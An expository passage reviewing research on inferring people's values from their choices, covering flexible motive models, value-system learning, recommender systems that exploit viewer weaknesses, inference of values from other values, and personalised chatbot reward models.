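An analyst who assumes that everybody wants points will fix s at 1. In one kind of round, A gave the masochistic player four points fewer than B and gave the other player two more, and the masochistic player always chose A. The analyst can explain this as generosity, because the score −4 + 2t is above zero if t is more than 2. In another kind of round, A gave the masochistic player four points fewer and the other player two fewer, and the masochistic player again chose A. Here the score is −4 − 2t, which is above zero only if t is less than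 −2. No value of t fits both choices, so the analyst has to conclude that the player made a mistake at least once. An analyst who lets s vary can explain every choice by setting s to −1.

Stanley and colleagues found that the best model of people's predictions allowed both weights to take any value between −1 and 1. Its error score was 5,811, compared with about 8,470 for the best of more than 15,000 models that sorted players into a few fixed types, and 13,272 for guessing. This suggests that people don't rely on a short list of motives when they watch somebody make choices, at least in a simple game with many rounds.

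But even the flexible analysis assumes that players tend to choose what they value. Someone could insist that the masochistic player wants as many points as possible but is always bad at getting them. The researchers can rule this out only because they wrote the player's program and decided what its weights mean.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger assumption. Its method learns how much weight each person gives to the values on a given list, such as saving time and saving fuel when choosing a route. It assumes that a person may give a value no weight but never prefers less of it. Suppose a driver takes a road that is slower and uses more fuel because he loves the sound of the engine struggling uphill. If time and fuel are the only values on the list, no weights the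 method allows will make his road the better choice. Adding engine noise to the list would solve the problem, but someone would have to think of it first.

With weak assumptions, the learner makes the opposite error and treats mistakes as tastes. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with simulated viewers who each choose whether to watch a video to the end. Some features of the video, such as its story, match what a viewer enjoys. Others, such as cliff-hangers, exploit what Gorman and Armstrong treat as a weakness. In the simulation,

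Chance of watching to the end = exp(−d² − w²)

where d is the distance between the video and what the viewer enjoys, and w is the distance between the video's tricks and the viewer's weaknesses. The value of the video to the viewer is 10 − 100d², compared with 0 for doing something else, so w doesn't affect it at all.

When a system with complete information about the viewers picked the videos they were most likely to finish, they finished about 77 per cent of them. On average, this left them 2.4 points worse off than if they had done something else. When a system picked the videos they would most enjoy, they finished only about 46 per cent but ended up about 3 points better off. A learner built on the assumption that people watch what they value would rate the first system as better for them.

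Gorman and Armstrong chose these formulas, so the numbers are no evidence of how much harm real recommendations do. They also decided in advance that being drawn to cliff-hangers is a weakness. A viewer who loves being left in suspense could object that they had counted her taste as an error.

Philosophers similarly differ over how much to assume. If a man kept fetching saucers of mud, a machine based on Anscombe's account would keep looking for what he wanted them for. A machine that used only Davidson's schema might infer that he wanted saucers of mud and start bringing him more.

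### Inferring values from other values

In a 2025 paper, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx proposes another source of evidence. He points out that people care about many things without ever having a chance to show it. He has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he would certainly prefer not to find one there. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way, because a scorpion would threaten other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as his health.

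De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that machines should make inferences of this kind. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, a simple learner may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. But she wants the vaccine because she doesn't want the flu, and a learner that understood this could predict that she will also avoid people who are coughing. He represents the value of an outcome o as

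V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes the person cares about

where r(o) is the value that o has for the person in itself. The impact on each of the other outcomes is the difference o makes, in the person's view, to how well things will probably go in that respect.

Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She thinks her chance of catching it is 20 per cent without the vaccine and 8 per cent with it. The expected value is −20 without the vaccine and −8 with it, so the impact of being vaccinated is 12. If she slightly dislikes needles, so that r is −2, being vaccinated is worth 10 to her overall. A machine could calculate the 12 from information it already had about Miriam and the flu, but it would have to learn the −2 separately.

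A muted radio has no effect on whether the man hears music or news, or on anything else he is known to care about. So before the machine sees him with a radio, it will predict that he doesn't care whether muted radios are on. If he does want them on, that value lies entirely in r, the separate part that his other values don't predict.

This doesn't make brute desires different in kind from other basic values. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's example of a man who exercises for his health and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but can't say why he hates pain. The value of avoiding pain is also in r. Anscombe would say that the man can stop giving reasons there because everyone can see what is bad about pain, whereas nobody can see what is good about a muted radio being on. The formula doesn't record this difference. A machine can guess that a stranger hates pain, but only because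 nearly everyone does, so de Font-Reaulx's inferences have to start from an assumption about the basic values that people share.

The proposal does better once the machine assigns some probability to a brute desire. If the man wants radios to be on, he should also care about whatever affects whether they are on. He should buy spare batteries, dislike power cuts and be pleased if his neighbour leaves a radio running. If he is acting out of habit, there is no reason to expect any of this. The desire therefore predicts some of his other values, even though they don't predict it, and the machine can look for them. This gives it many more tests like the offer to turn on a radio in the next room. These tests all assume that a person who wants something will usually want the means to it, which is also a normative assumption, though few people would reject it.

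De Font-Reaulx hasn't tested the idea in an experiment, and he leaves open what a machine should do with some of the values it discovers. He asks whether it should help someone smoke who wants to only because they falsely believe smoking is nearly harmless. The case of the man with the radios is harder, because he may have no false belief to correct. Even certainty that he wants the radios on wouldn't settle whether he has any reason to turn them on.

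### One reward function for everybody?

Many of today's chatbots learn from what people prefer, but not usually from what each person prefers. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers combine all the comparisons to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. They then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. The usual formula is

P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

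where r is the score of an answer and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a large lead for A gives a probability close to 1.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) explains what goes wrong when a chatbot's users disagree. Suppose 51 per cent of users prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer another. If the chatbot always gives the more popular answer, it disappoints 49 per cent of users every time. If it gives each answer in proportion to its popularity, it disappoints everybody about half the time. It can't do better without information about the individual user.

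They therefore give each person a separate reward function, but build them all from the same parts. The program learns a set of features from everyone's comparisons. For each user, it then learns only how much weight to give each feature:

Score of an answer for user h = the sum of h's weight for each feature × the amount of that feature in the answer

To test this, Barreto and colleagues invented users who either liked or disliked each of 13 features of an answer, such as its length and the number of adverbs in it. They didn't give the program these features, so it had to find its own. After training on comparisons by other invented users, it predicted the choices of 500 new ones correctly about 70 per cent of the time, using just 10 comparisons from each. Two general-purpose language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance with the same 10 comparisons, though newer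 models might do better.

The wish for more adverbs is as brute as the desire for radios to be on, since these users had no further reason for it. The program could learn it because enough other users had liked or disliked adverbs to make them one of the features. But the users made no mistakes and always picked the answer that scored higher, so the program could safely treat every choice as a sign of taste.

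Barreto and colleagues also ran tests that replaced the invented users with reward models trained on real people's preferences. Their program matched or beat a single shared reward model in most of these tests. But each reward model that replaced a user had already averaged many people's preferences, so the tests don't show whether the program can learn one real person's tastes.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) looked for individual tastes in real people's choices. They used two collections of comparisons between chatbot answers, one from 1,029 people and the other from 200. Their method gives each person a reward function with a part that everybody shares and a part unique to that person. They could then remove the personal part and see how much worse the predictions became.

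Removing it made almost no difference. In the collection with 200 people, which had the most thorough test, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result was the same for the 141 people who had made at least 200 comparisons each. The shared part did help, raising accuracy about three points above that of an existing reward model.

To check that their method could find individual tastes, Eldagla and colleagues tried it on 60 invented users with strongly conflicting preferences. Each user's own reward function predicted their choices about 40 percentage points better than another user's did. For the real people, someone else's reward function predicted choices just as well as their own.

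Eldagla and colleagues warn against concluding that people's tastes in chatbot answers hardly differ. They say the real users' individual preferences may have been weaker than the invented ones, or the program may have represented them differently. The test with invented users can't settle this. The method uses a long list of numbers that an existing reward model produces for each answer, rather than the answer itself, and the researchers defined the invented users' tastes in terms of those same numbers. So the test shows that the method can find tastes that the numbers capture, but not that the numbers capture real people's tastes.

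A result from Barreto and colleagues makes this worry more serious. They trained a program to learn features from everyone's comparisons, without labels for who had made each one, and then adjusted the weights for each new user. This was no better than using one reward function for everybody, which suggests that features learned from pooled choices can leave out what people disagree about.

Suppose a user always prefers the answer with a prime number of words. Anyone who knew her rule could predict every choice she made. But if nothing in the program's numbers reflects whether a word count is prime, no set of weights will fit her choices, and the program will treat them as noise.
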